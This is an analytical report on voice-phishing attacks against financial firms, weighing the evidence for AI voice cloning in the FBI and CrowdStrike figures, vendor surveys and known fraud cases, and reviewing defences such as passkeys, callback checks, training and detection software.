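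The $5 assumption may also overstate the cost of human callers, since groups that use Work Panel pay their callers by results. Even if the conversation is automated, someone may still have to enter each password and code on the real site by hand, and 192 logins would take far more of that person's time than 30.

Automation could still help a group that can't find enough good callers, since software can make many calls at once. None of these experiments tests whether current software persuades real employees about as well as a hired caller does.

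### What a fake help desk would gain

Most employees wouldn't recognise a technician's voice, so cloning it would add little to a help-desk call. Nearly half of the unwarned employees did what the Dutch students asked, even though the students weren't imitating anyone.

A group might clone a stranger's voice just to make its automated calls sound natural, since clones sounded more human than generic voices to listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues. Proof that a caller used a clone would therefore not show that the caller impersonated an executive or a colleague.

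Changing a hired caller's accent might be more useful to criminals, who advertise for fluent English speakers without an accent. Software that changed accents would let them recruit from many more countries. The effect of accent on victims is less clear. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which accent influenced how people responded to vishing. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, a recording with an American accent possibly tricked 6 of 300 people, and one with an Indian accent possibly tricked 3 of 300. These numbers are too small to establish a difference.

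Live voice conversion may not give a caller the right accent by itself. An accent depends partly on pronunciation, and software that changes only the sound of the voice can leave pronunciation unchanged. An automated caller avoids this problem because its operator can choose a voice with the right accent.

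## Recorded cases and statistics of cloned-voice fraud

Criminals had reportedly used cloned voices against companies for years before the calls to the hedge funds. In most published cases, the caller imitated a known executive or politician to get money or a favour, whereas callers in the wider campaign that Google described posed as IT staff to get login details.

### Early cases, from 2023 and 2024

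The case most like the wider campaign is the August 2023 breach of Retool, which makes software for building internal business tools. The attackers sent employees text messages that seemed to come from the IT team, and one employee entered login details on a fake page. A caller then phoned that employee, claiming to be a member of the IT team. Retool wrote afterwards that the caller had deepfaked the real team member's voice and knew the office floor plan, the staff and the company's procedures. The employee grew suspicious during the call but still gave the caller another MFA code. The attackers used it to add their own device to the employee's account, then took over the accounts of 27 Retool customers.

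Retool published no recording and did not explain how it knew software had produced the voice. The clone may also have contributed little to the attack, because the caller already had the employee's password and a good deal of inside knowledge.

The Arup fraud of early 2024 involved a fake video meeting. According to 量子位, an employee in the British engineering firm's Hong Kong office doubted a request for urgent payments until the chief financial officer and several familiar colleagues appeared on screen. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million to five local bank accounts. When the article was published in August 2026, police had arrested nobody and Arup had not recovered the money.

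Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had probably prepared the meeting in advance by adding synthetic voices to public footage of the staff. A police finding is better evidence than a victim's impression. But a prepared recording doesn't have to answer questions, so the case is little help in judging whether a clone could have kept up a live phone conversation with a hedge fund analyst.

The attempt on Ferrari in July 2024 involved a live call. An executive received WhatsApp messages, supposedly from the chief executive, about a confidential acquisition, and then a phone call about the deal. According to 量子位, the executive asked for the title of a book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. Press reports at the time said the voice had the chief executive's southern Italian accent but sounded slightly mechanical.

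The caller didn't answer the question about the book, which proves that the caller was an impostor. A human mimic wouldn't have known the book either, so the evidence for a voice clone is what the executive heard.

### Ministers and officials in 2025

In February 2025, callers using the name of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked several of the country's best-known business people for urgent transfers, supposedly to free hostages. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which Italian police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. Crosetto denied making the calls, which established that he had been impersonated. The evidence that his voice had been cloned was mainly that it had convinced people.

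The impersonation of senior American officials resembled the attacks on financial firms more closely, because the criminals wanted access to accounts. The FBI warned in May 2025 that they were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages to win recipients' trust and then get into their personal accounts. That summer, the State Department told its staff that somebody posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The FBI issued a second warning in December because the impersonation was continuing.

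Like the Arup meeting, the voicemails did not need a clone that could answer questions.

| Case | Voice supposedly copied | What the criminals wanted | Outcome | Main public evidence of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retool, 2023 | A member of the IT team | An MFA code | Break-in affecting 27 customers | The company's statement |
| Arup, 2024 | The finance chief and colleagues | Bank transfers | $25.6 million lost | Police statements |
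| Ferrari, 2024 | The chief executive | Help with a secret acquisition | The caller hung up | The executive's impression |
| Crosetto, 2025 | The defence minister | Money for a supposed ransom | Almost €1 million sent, then frozen | The recipients' impressions |
| US officials, 2025 | Senior officials, including Rubio | Trust, then access to accounts | Officials said the Rubio attempts failed | FBI and State Department statements |

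In four of the five cases, the impersonation depended on a voice that the target knew personally or from television. Retool is the exception, since posing as IT staff often works without a clone. If Retool was right about the voice, attackers have already combined a help-desk story with a clone of a particular technician's voice. A similar call to a hedge fund would then be possible, but the evidence is a single case from three years earlier that depends on one company's account.

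These cases also can't show how common cloning is, because newspapers cover frauds that involve famous names or very large sums, and companies have little reason to publicise smaller ones.

### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public and businesses. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of almost $21 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). About 2% of the complaints (22,364) carried the label "AI related". These accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total.

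The label means only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It covers chatbots, fake photographs, invented social media profiles and videos of celebrities as well as voices. The PYMNTS headline *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* overstates this, since a complaint can mention AI even if AI did not drive the scam.

Fake investments account for $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI describes scammers using AI to write thousands of different conversations and to make videos of trusted figures recommending a scheme. The types of crime closest to the cases above are much smaller:

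| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of that crime's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
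| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending a payment to a criminal. Despite the name, it can involve phone calls and online meetings, so a fraud like Arup's would probably fall under it. The $30 million includes losses from emails written by a chatbot and from payments requested in a cloned voice, and the FBI doesn't separate the two.

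The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. The listed complaints add up to only 13,496, about 60% of those with the AI label, and their losses add up to about $799 million. The table for all complaints has the same gap, probably because the FBI's analysts did not assign every complaint to one of the listed types. The number of AI-related business payment frauds could therefore be higher than 135.

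The report's only figure closely tied to voice cloning is the more than $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI describes these as calls that use voice cloning, but it doesn't give the number of victims who heard a clone, and people were running this scam with ordinary voices long before the software existed.

Victims reported losing about $360 million to account takeovers in some 4,700 complaints, about ten times the reported losses from AI-related business email compromise and distress scams combined. The FBI's related warning describes criminals who call or message people while posing as a bank's support staff. Like a fake help-desk call, this fraud doesn't require imitating a familiar voice.

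A hedge fund's report of a fake IT call would be hard to find in these figures. The FBI assigns each complaint one type of crime, and this one could count as phishing, which also covers emails and texts, or as a data breach, extortion or fake technical support. Whether it was labeled as involving AI would depend on how the fund described the call. A fund fooled by a very good clone might not mention AI, and a security manager who had read about "AI vishing" might use the phrase for a call from a human impostor.

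Losses are a poor measure of this kind of attack too. The FBI notes that criminals who use fake voices in online job interviews generally want access to a company's network, so these cases seem to involve little direct loss. A stolen login also causes no loss until someone uses it. The FBI warns that its ransomware total leaves out lost business and staff time, that some victims report no loss, and that others go directly to a local FBI office.

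The FBI began applying the AI label in 2025, so the report can't show whether AI-related fraud is rising.

### Where the 442% figure comes from

Articles about voice cloning often cite a 442% rise in vishing. The figure comes from the *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) by CrowdStrike, which sells security software and monitors its customers' systems for intruders. CrowdStrike found about 5.4 times as many vishing attacks in the second half of 2024 as in the first.

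The numbers behind the 442% rise were small. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike sees ‘massive increase’ in voice phishing* (2025) gives monthly counts of 33, 55, 64 and 93 intrusions for September to December 2024, a total of 245. If July and August each had no more than September, a 442% rise from the first half of 2024 to the second implies between 45 and 57 intrusions in the first half, across all of CrowdStrike's customers.

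Those were break-ins or attempts that had got far enough to leave traces in a customer's systems. In the same series, CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) counts detected intrusions in which vishing was the likely way in. The total excludes calls that an employee ends in the first minute and attacks on companies that aren't CrowdStrike customers.

The count doesn't depend on whether the caller used AI. It includes callers who pose as the help desk and callers who phone the help desk posing as employees. In the detailed example in the 2025 report, a group floods an employee's inbox with spam, then calls posing as IT support and offers to fix it. The employee lets the caller control the computer through an ordinary support program. CrowdStrike does not mention a synthetic voice.

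CrowdStrike (2025) still linked the figure to AI in the headline material of a press release, which announces a "442% increase in vishing as GenAI-driven social engineering attacks increase". But Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on attackers, told IT Brew that attackers were going after people because technical defences were getting stronger. The report's foreword describes criminal use of AI at that point as "largely iterative and evolutionary".

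Later writers changed the dates of the 442% increase. 量子位 presents it as growth in vishing worldwide since 2025. Notebookcheck's *CrowdStrike reports a 136 percent surge in cloud intrusions and AI-enabled threats* dates it to the year from July 2024 to June 2025. A reader of either article in August 2026 could easily have taken the figure for recent news, although the period it describes had ended some 20 months earlier.

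CrowdStrike has since published more recent comparisons, including one in CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025):

| Finding | Periods compared |
|---|---|
| Up 442% | Second half of 2024 with first half of 2024 |
| Already more than the previous year's total | First half of 2025 with all of 2024 |
| Up 134% | All of 2025 with all of 2024 |
| Twice as many | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 |

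The 134% increase is the most useful figure for judging the trend because it compares full years, so one quiet spring distorts it less. Under the same assumption about July and August, CrowdStrike would have detected about 290 to 370 vishing intrusions in 2024 and 680 to 860 in 2025. These estimates are rough, and the company may have revised its counts since early 2025, but they suggest a yearly total in the hundreds.

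The growth is probably real, because it continued for two years and fits the rise of the groups that Google and Okta describe. Some of it could still come from better detection. CrowdStrike says that two of the most active groups in 2026 usually didn't touch computers managed by the victim's company, so investigators needed records from the login system and cloud applications to see them. If more customers shared those records with CrowdStrike, it would find more intrusions even with the same number of attacks.

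CrowdStrike's explanation of why vishing works doesn't rely on cloning either. In its 2026 report, the company credits "human-to-human interaction", which it considers more persuasive than a phishing email, and describes callers who pose as IT staff with a trivial problem to fix. Its figures are good evidence that phone attacks on companies have increased, but they don't include an estimate of how many callers used AI.

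量子位 gives several other numbers without naming a source. It says about 70% of organisations had experienced vishing in the past year, and that companies lost an average of $14 million a year to it. The $14 million average is hard to believe. At that rate, 218 companies would have lost as much as all the victims of business email compromise who complained to the FBI in 2025. An average that high would need very good evidence, even allowing for losses that companies don't report.

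### Surveys by companies that sell defences

On 4 August 2026, the day before Bloomberg reported the calls to the hedge funds, Mutare announced its yearly survey on phone threats. Mutare sells a "voice firewall" that blocks unwanted calls before they reach employees. InvestmentNews used the survey two days later in its article on the attacks, reporting that vishing had "reached a tipping point" according to a new report. The phrase comes from the title of Mutare's press release, *2026 Voice Threat Survey Reveals Voice Security Has Reached a Tipping Point* (2026).

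Mutare surveyed IT and cybersecurity professionals. PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* reports that healthcare and technology each accounted for 29.4% of respondents, and financial services for only 7.1%. Neither the press release nor the article gives the number of respondents.

When asked which phone threats were affecting their business, 53.6% of the organisations named robocalls, 51.2% spam calls and 38.9% voice phishing. The survey also found that 45% were somewhat concerned and 22.3% extremely concerned about AI voice attacks and deepfakes. These levels of concern don't show how often anyone cloned a voice, because people can reasonably worry about an attack that has never happened to their company.

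The finding that 93% want phone security included in companies' risk management programmes is the least informative, because few security professionals would say that a company should leave a known risk out of its plans. It also favours the kind of product Mutare sells.

Mutare's *2026 Voice Threat Survey* (2026) is described as "an independent study" in the press release and "a proprietary study" on its web page. For an earlier edition, Mutare (2024) collected anonymous answers on iPads around two technology conferences. The questions took less than three minutes, and participants received a Starbucks gift card. If Mutare used a similar method in 2026, its respondents were attendees of such events who were willing to stop at a stand, which is not a representative sample of companies.

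Other sellers publish similar research. Modulate (2025) surveyed 154 American professionals online in September 2025, selected by job title from industries that deal with customers and manage risk. It reports that 97% knew about AI tools for detecting voice fraud and that nearly half were not confident in their ability to detect it. Modulate does disclose who was surveyed and how many, but the results cover only awareness and confidence, and each respondent accounts for more than half a percentage point.

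*AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting*, from Hiya, a company that sells call protection, comes closer to measuring the calls themselves. In Hiya's survey, 31% of consumers said they had received a deepfake voice call. They may have been right, or they may have heard a robocall with a generic synthetic voice, a bad connection or a person reading stiffly from a script. Someone fooled by a clone would have answered no.

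### Why nobody has a good count

When few calls use cloned voices, mistakes like these can inflate the count of clones. Suppose companies receive 1,000 vishing calls, 50 of them in a cloned voice, and the employees judge voices as well as the listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues, who recognised 61% of clones and 67% of real voices. The employees would correctly report about 31 clones, but they would also mistake about 314 of the 950 human callers for AI. If surveyed, they would report 34% of the calls as cloned, when the true share was 5%.

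If criminals switched to cloning and the true share rose to 50%, the same survey would report 47%. Cloning would have become ten times as common, but the reported share would have risen by less than half.

Real employees would probably report far fewer clones than the example suggests, because nobody would be asking them to judge the voice. They might report more after a week of headlines about AI voices, so a rise in reports could come from the news coverage alone.

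Recordings would solve much of this problem, but employers rarely have them when the call goes to a personal mobile. CrowdStrike says that security teams can't detect a vishing call itself and have to look for what happens afterwards. It also says that these calls leave investigators less evidence than phishing emails or texts do. The traces, such as a new login or a new MFA device, look the same whether the caller used a cloned voice or an ordinary one.

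Even a company with a recording might not get a firm answer, because a detection tool can miss a clone or flag a human voice as one. In the example of 1,000 calls, where clones are rare, a tool that wrongly flags 5% of human callers would produce about as many false alarms as correct detections. A useful count of cloned-voice calls would need a large set of recordings and a known error rate for the tool.

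Customer call centres are the most likely place to get one. The retirement company TIAA told PLANADVISER that it has used voiceprints to identify customers since 2016 and that trained staff monitor calls for unusual activity. Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower also use voice-based tools. Companies like these could test a random sample of calls each year with the same method and publish the results. The results would cover criminals who imitate customers to get into their accounts, but not a fake IT technician who rings an analyst's mobile.

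## What has been shown to stop such attacks

A company can block the relay attack without knowing whether the caller's voice is cloned, because the attackers still need a password and a second proof that they can pass on to the real login page. Passkeys and security keys, which leave the employee with no second proof to give the attackers, have the best evidence. The evidence for other defences is weaker, and for some of the most popular ones it is discouraging.

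### How a passkey defeats the relay

A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that holds the same kind of credential as a passkey on a phone or laptop. Both use a standard called FIDO2. When the site sends its challenge, three steps tie the login to the site's address:

1. The browser checks the address of the page that is asking. It lets the device use only a passkey created for that address.
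2. The employee touches the key or unlocks the phone. The device then signs the challenge together with a record of the page's address.
3. The site checks the signature, that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own. Only then does it issue a session token.

In a relay attack, the attacker can forward the real site's challenge to the fake page, but the login fails because the browser finds no passkey for the lookalike domain. The attacker can't change the address that the browser checks, even if the fake page copies the company's logo.

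The fake page could ask the employee to create a new passkey, but that passkey would belong to the lookalike domain, and the company's site would have no matching public key. Even if a faulty browser skipped the check in step 1, the signed data would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) calls such signatures "origin-bound" and notes that the private key never leaves the device, so a caller can't persuade the employee to read it out.

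In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two attacks to test these protections. One used a corrupted security device that generated keys the attacker already knew. The other changed the browser's list of trusted certificate issuers so that it accepted an imitation site as genuine, and intercepted the user's traffic. A caller with only a phone and a fake page cannot carry out either attack. The researchers concluded that successful attacks take substantial effort and that passkeys largely resist phishing, as claimed.

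### Results at organisations that switched

The clearest real case is from July 2022, when employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages that led to a fake login page. Cloudflare (2022) confirmed that three of them entered their usernames and passwords. The company had given every employee a security key, and the attackers could not log in without one. Cloudflare said the same attack would have worked against most systems that rely on codes.

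This is good evidence because the deception worked and the break-in still failed. But it is one company's account of one attack, and Cloudflare sells security services. The attackers used text messages instead of calls, but that makes no difference once an employee has opened the page.

The US Department of Agriculture shows that a large organisation can make the switch. It introduced FIDO logins for about 40,000 staff, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard. Most federal agencies use smart cards, but these didn't suit all of the department's staff. CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, a case study by the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that seasonal workers couldn't get the standard cards and that some laboratory staff had to decontaminate their equipment, which destroyed the cards.

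FIDO authentication stops phishers from compromising an account through the login itself, but an employee can still be talked into approving a password reset or installing remote-control software. CISA's *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication* therefore goes too far when it states that attackers can't compromise an account even if staff do everything a phisher asks.

*Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) gives figures for a 12-week passkey deployment with 1,200 users. Nobody lost an account to an attacker. Users logged in on the first attempt 98% of the time, the same as with passwords. Help-desk tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week.

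The absence of takeovers is weak evidence that passkeys prevented them. If attackers normally took over one account per 1,000 employees a year, a group this size would average about 0.3 takeovers in 12 weeks, so zero would be the most likely result with passwords too. The fall in tickets may also be unusually large, since the starting rate was high, at about 154 tickets a week for 1,200 people. But the figures suggest that passkeys need not make logging in harder.

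Okta reports that FastPass, its phishing-resistant login, stopped every takeover attempt Okta observed that used VoidProxy, a relay kit that attackers rent. Okta sells FastPass, but the result is what one would expect from how FastPass works.

### Ways round a passkey

If a company introduces passkeys but leaves texted codes switched on for people who forget their device, an attacker only has to persuade an employee to use a code. Okta's *Threat actors* describes callers asking employees with powerful accounts to unplug their security keys, in the hope that the login page would offer a weaker method. In more recent attacks, fake pages led employees to think their key was faulty.

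The remedy is a policy that refuses every weaker login method, so that employees cannot use one. GuidePoint Security thinks the attackers in the wider campaign exploited companies that had only partly moved to phishing-resistant logins. Such gaps may become rarer. Microsoft is making passkeys the default for its company accounts and planned to retire text and voice codes by the end of 2026, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine.

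Attackers can also get in through account recovery. In a post on recovery and enrolment, Okta describes a group, active since at least June 2026, that looks for companies with a public "forgot password" link. The attackers check which proofs the reset process accepts, then start a reset while on the phone to the employee, who approves it or reads out a code. Okta has not seen this group use fake login pages, so a list of lookalike domains would not help against it. A help desk that resets logins over the phone has a similar weakness, which the callers of 2022 exploited by posing as employees.

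Attackers can also register their own passkey. In July 2026, Bordjiba described how the kit used under the Pink brand seems to do this. The fake pages first collect the employee's password and code, which an operator uses to log in to the real account. The next pages imitate passkey setup to keep the employee busy. They ask the employee to save a "recovery key" of random words, like those that protect cryptocurrency wallets, and then to confirm the last word. Real Microsoft passkeys don't involve such a phrase.

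Meanwhile, the attacker probably registers a passkey in the real account. Microsoft then emails the employee a genuine notice that a passkey has been added, which the employee is expecting. Bordjiba inferred this sequence from the kit's code and had not observed a compromised Microsoft account.

The trick works best on companies that are moving to passkeys, because their employees still use login codes, which they can be tricked into giving away. The timing also helps the attackers, because since May Microsoft has let companies prompt staff to set up passkeys when they sign in, and some of these prompts are on by default. Once attackers add their own passkey to an account, the login system treats it like any other.

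Okta recommends that companies require employees to log in with a phishing-resistant method before they can add or change such a method. In the strictest version, the company gives each employee a pre-registered physical key, so a code is never enough to get in. Every employee should also have a second device or a spare key. Someone who loses a phone can then use the backup to set up a replacement, and the company can remove the "forgot password" link.

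These rules can inconvenience staff. Okta's setup guide, *Require phishing-resistant authenticator to enroll additional authenticators*, warns that employees without a portable key may be unable to enrol some other devices. New employees have no trusted login yet, so Okta suggests checking their identity documents or letting them enrol from a trusted network for the first few days.

Some attacks avoid the login, so they can succeed even if the employee has used a passkey correctly. If a caller persuades an employee to install remote-control software, as UNC3753's callers try to do, the attacker can use a computer on which the employee is already logged in. Okta also tracks a group that asks employees to authorise an application the attackers control.

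### Callbacks, device rules, alerts and shorter sessions

Companies that can't switch fully to passkeys have other defences, and those that have switched still need some of them.

| Defence | What it blocks | What can still get through | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback verification | Impostors with any kind of voice | A call that the employee doesn't think to check | A few minutes per call, and a help desk that answers promptly |
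| Access only from managed devices | Logins from the attacker's own computer | Remote control of the employee's computer | No work on personal devices |
| Alerts on new MFA devices | Nothing directly, but they can cut an intrusion short | Files copied before anyone responds | Little for most staff, but more checks for the security team |
| Shorter sessions | Later use of a stolen session token | Immediate copying, or a new login with the attacker's own MFA device | More frequent logins |

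In its warning *Voice Phishing Campaign Targets Hedge Funds and Financial Services Firms*, the compliance consultancy ACA Group advises firms to set up a way to verify IT staff. GuidePoint Security recommends callback verification, but neither company cites a trial of the measure it recommends.

Calling the help desk back works even when the caller has faked its number, but the employee has to hang up on someone who sounds helpful and says the matter is urgent. A firm can make that easier by telling staff that IT expects callbacks and won't mind them. The help desk also needs a record of its outgoing calls so that whoever answers can tell whether a colleague made the first one. When a caller claims to be an employee, the help desk can likewise call back on the number in the staff records.

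Evidence from real break-ins gives some support to rules that allow access only from managed devices, which are devices the company has set up and can recognise. Larsen and colleagues published two sample log entries from file thefts, and both record the attacker's computer as unmanaged. A managed-device rule covering those file stores should have blocked the requests.

The attackers made their scripts identify themselves as Microsoft Office, which got them past basic access filters. Such a rule therefore has to check the device itself and ignore how the software identifies itself. The rule also stops analysts from opening documents on home computers, which some firms will find hard to accept.

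Larsen and colleagues recommend an alert for any new MFA device registered immediately after a failed or abandoned login challenge. Alerting on every new device would make suspicious ones hard to spot during a passkey rollout, when hundreds of employees may add devices in the same week. In a related attack, Obsidian Security, which monitors cloud applications, found that the intruder had enrolled a simulated Android phone named "Passkey". Security teams can search for that name, but attackers can easily change it.

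The alert should go to the security team, because the attackers delete warnings from the employee's mailbox. The team also needs to respond quickly, since Unit 42 found scripts running within minutes of a call. A company could automatically block a new device from sensitive files until someone has checked the device.

Some alerts miss the theft because they count only downloads. Larsen and colleagues found attackers fetching files in a way that Microsoft's logs often recorded as "accessed" instead of "downloaded". They recommend software that detects when someone types a company password into an unapproved site. A detection can trigger a password reset, but only if the employee opens the fake page in a browser the company manages.

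Shortening login sessions is the least effective measure on its own. A script that copies ten files a second can take 36,000 in an hour, so even a one-hour session could be very damaging. Frequent logins may also get employees used to approving requests without reading them.

### Trials of awareness training

Researchers have tested training much more thoroughly than callbacks or device rules, but mostly with email, and the results are poor. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Employees trained after falling for a test had a failure rate less than two percentage points below that of untrained employees. Employees who had recently completed the yearly security course did no better than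 those who had taken it long before. Most people spent very little time on the training pages.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported a similar result from a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. Training shown to people who fell for a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant, and could make them more susceptible.

But the same study found that when employees could report suspicious emails, their combined reports identified new campaigns quickly. The extra work for the company was manageable, and employees kept reporting over long periods. A firm could do the same with phone calls. One analyst who hangs up and reports the call can protect colleagues who haven't been called yet, even if most of them would have believed the story.

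Email results may not carry over to phone calls. An employee can reread an email or show it to a colleague, but a caller can answer doubts immediately and keep the employee talking, which could make training harder to apply. On the other hand, a simple rule such as "hang up and call back" may be easier to remember than a list of signs of a fake email.

The most relevant phone trial is the Dutch university experiment by Bullée and colleagues, in which callers asked employees to run an unfamiliar program. The researchers called 26 people who had received no warning and 22 who had taken part in an awareness campaign about such scams.

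| When the employee was warned | People called | People who complied |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week before the call | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks before the call | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The researchers concluded that the warning worked briefly and then wore off. Each warned group had only 11 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and it may not disappear within a week. But other experiments also find benefits soon after a warning. In the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues, the strongest warnings cut disclosure by more than half.

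*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists another encouraging result from a 2017 email experiment with 355 university students and staff. Mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause before they act, reduced susceptibility more than an additional set of rules did. The test email arrived only ten days later, so this experiment doesn't show a lasting effect either.

If the effect of a warning fades this quickly, a course in January will do little for an employee who gets a call in August. A short message should help more if it is sent on the day other firms report such calls. It could describe the caller's story and tell staff who to contact.

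Alvarez and colleagues advise financial firms to update their training to cover AI voice mimicry, fake help desks and calls to personal phones. Teaching staff to listen for a robotic voice could backfire, because a hired human caller would pass that test.

### Software that detects synthetic speech

Detection software looks for traces that speech synthesis leaves in a recording. It often does well on laboratory collections, where the fake voices resemble those it was trained on. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test collection that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, instead uses fakes that circulated online in 2024, including many hours of audio. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real, freely available audio detectors scored 48% lower on it than on older collections. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

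Cloning and detection tools have both changed since 2024, so these results don't measure the accuracy of products now on sale. The test also used online recordings, but a company would need the software to work on live phone calls, which have poorer sound.

Even a much better detector has a problem when clones are rare. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that the software catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of other calls. These are the results for a million calls:

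| | Cloned voice | Other calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 19,998 | 20,093 |

Only 95 of the 20,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 211. Staff who investigate 210 false alarms for every clone will probably start ignoring the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 ordinary calls.

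The same software is more useful for calls that someone already finds suspicious. If 10 out of 100 such calls used a clone, the software would raise about 11 alarms, and more than 9 would be correct. A bank could use it this way as a second check on a large transfer. When a caller claims to be from IT, calling back is cheaper and also catches human impostors.

Even a perfect AI-voice detector would not stop a caller who speaks in their own voice, as the callers in Google's cases seem to have done. It would correctly classify the voice as human, and an employee might take that as a sign that the caller was genuine.

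### Shared warnings

An attack on one firm can serve as a warning to others if they hear about it soon enough. At the end of March 2026, FINRA, which regulates broker-dealers, launched a portal for sharing such warnings, the Financial Intelligence Fusion Center. Member firms send in suspicious emails and other signs of an attack. FINRA's staff compare the reports, remove the names of the firms and send out warnings.

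According to a podcast about the portal (FINRA, 2026), three firms submitted what seemed to be the same phishing email on its first day. Within two hours, staff had sent every firm that had joined an alert with information they could use to filter out the emails. This shows that the portal can be fast, although FINRA chose the example and doesn't say how many firms acted on the alert.

By 12 August, more than 1,000 firms, nearly a third of FINRA's members, had enrolled in its portal, according to *FIFC Reaches 1,000 Users* (FINRA, 2026). Joining is voluntary, and firms can read the warnings without contributing. But FINRA built the portal for its members, so most hedge funds can't count on getting its alerts directly.

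FINRA reportedly contacted members about the August calls, but *Guidance*, its public list of notices, had no alert about the calls as of 26 November. The list does include other alerts from the same period, such as one on 25 August about a data extortion group called ExfilSquad. FINRA may have warned members through the portal, where outsiders can't see the alerts.

On 10 August, five days after the Bloomberg story, FINRA published *Cybersecurity Effective Practices* (2026), a set of 12 security practices for its members. It recommends training staff to recognise vishing, sharing signs of attacks with other firms, and using MFA for outside access and powerful accounts. Its advice on logins doesn't specify phishing-resistant MFA, so a firm could follow it with texted codes and still be open to a relay attack. The document creates no new legal duties.

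Shared lists of malicious domains soon go out of date, and the attackers registered a new domain the day after Google published its list. GuidePoint Security suggests blocking any domain less than 30 days old. That would block new fake pages before anyone reports them, but only for employees on the company's network. An analyst who opens the page on a personal phone using mobile data would still see it.

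A description of the call should stay useful for longer than a domain name. The attackers can replace a domain in minutes, but they had been telling targets about a compulsory passkey or MFA update since at least the spring.

### What firms have to report

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-P, the main federal privacy rule for investment firms, sets the 30-day limit for notifying affected people. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity and Cyber-Enabled Fraud*, the current version took effect on 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones, so both groups had to comply by the time of the August calls.

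The rule also requires firms to have written procedures for detecting and responding to break-ins and for overseeing their service providers. This oversight matters for a fund that pays another company to run its help desk, because a careless account reset by that company can let an attacker get around the fund's login rules.

A failed call doesn't expose anyone's information, so the firm has nobody to notify. But FINRA's *Cybersecurity* page says even an unsuccessful incident could require its members to file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury. These reports can help investigators connect attacks, but they are secret by law, so other firms can't learn from them directly.

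Public notices arrive too late to warn the next target. In the six weeks between the Apollo break-in and the firm's letter, UNC6671 set up pages for many other firms. The 30-day limit gives a firm time to work out whose data an intruder saw. A fund can learn what callers said at another fund yesterday only if someone there chooses to tell it.
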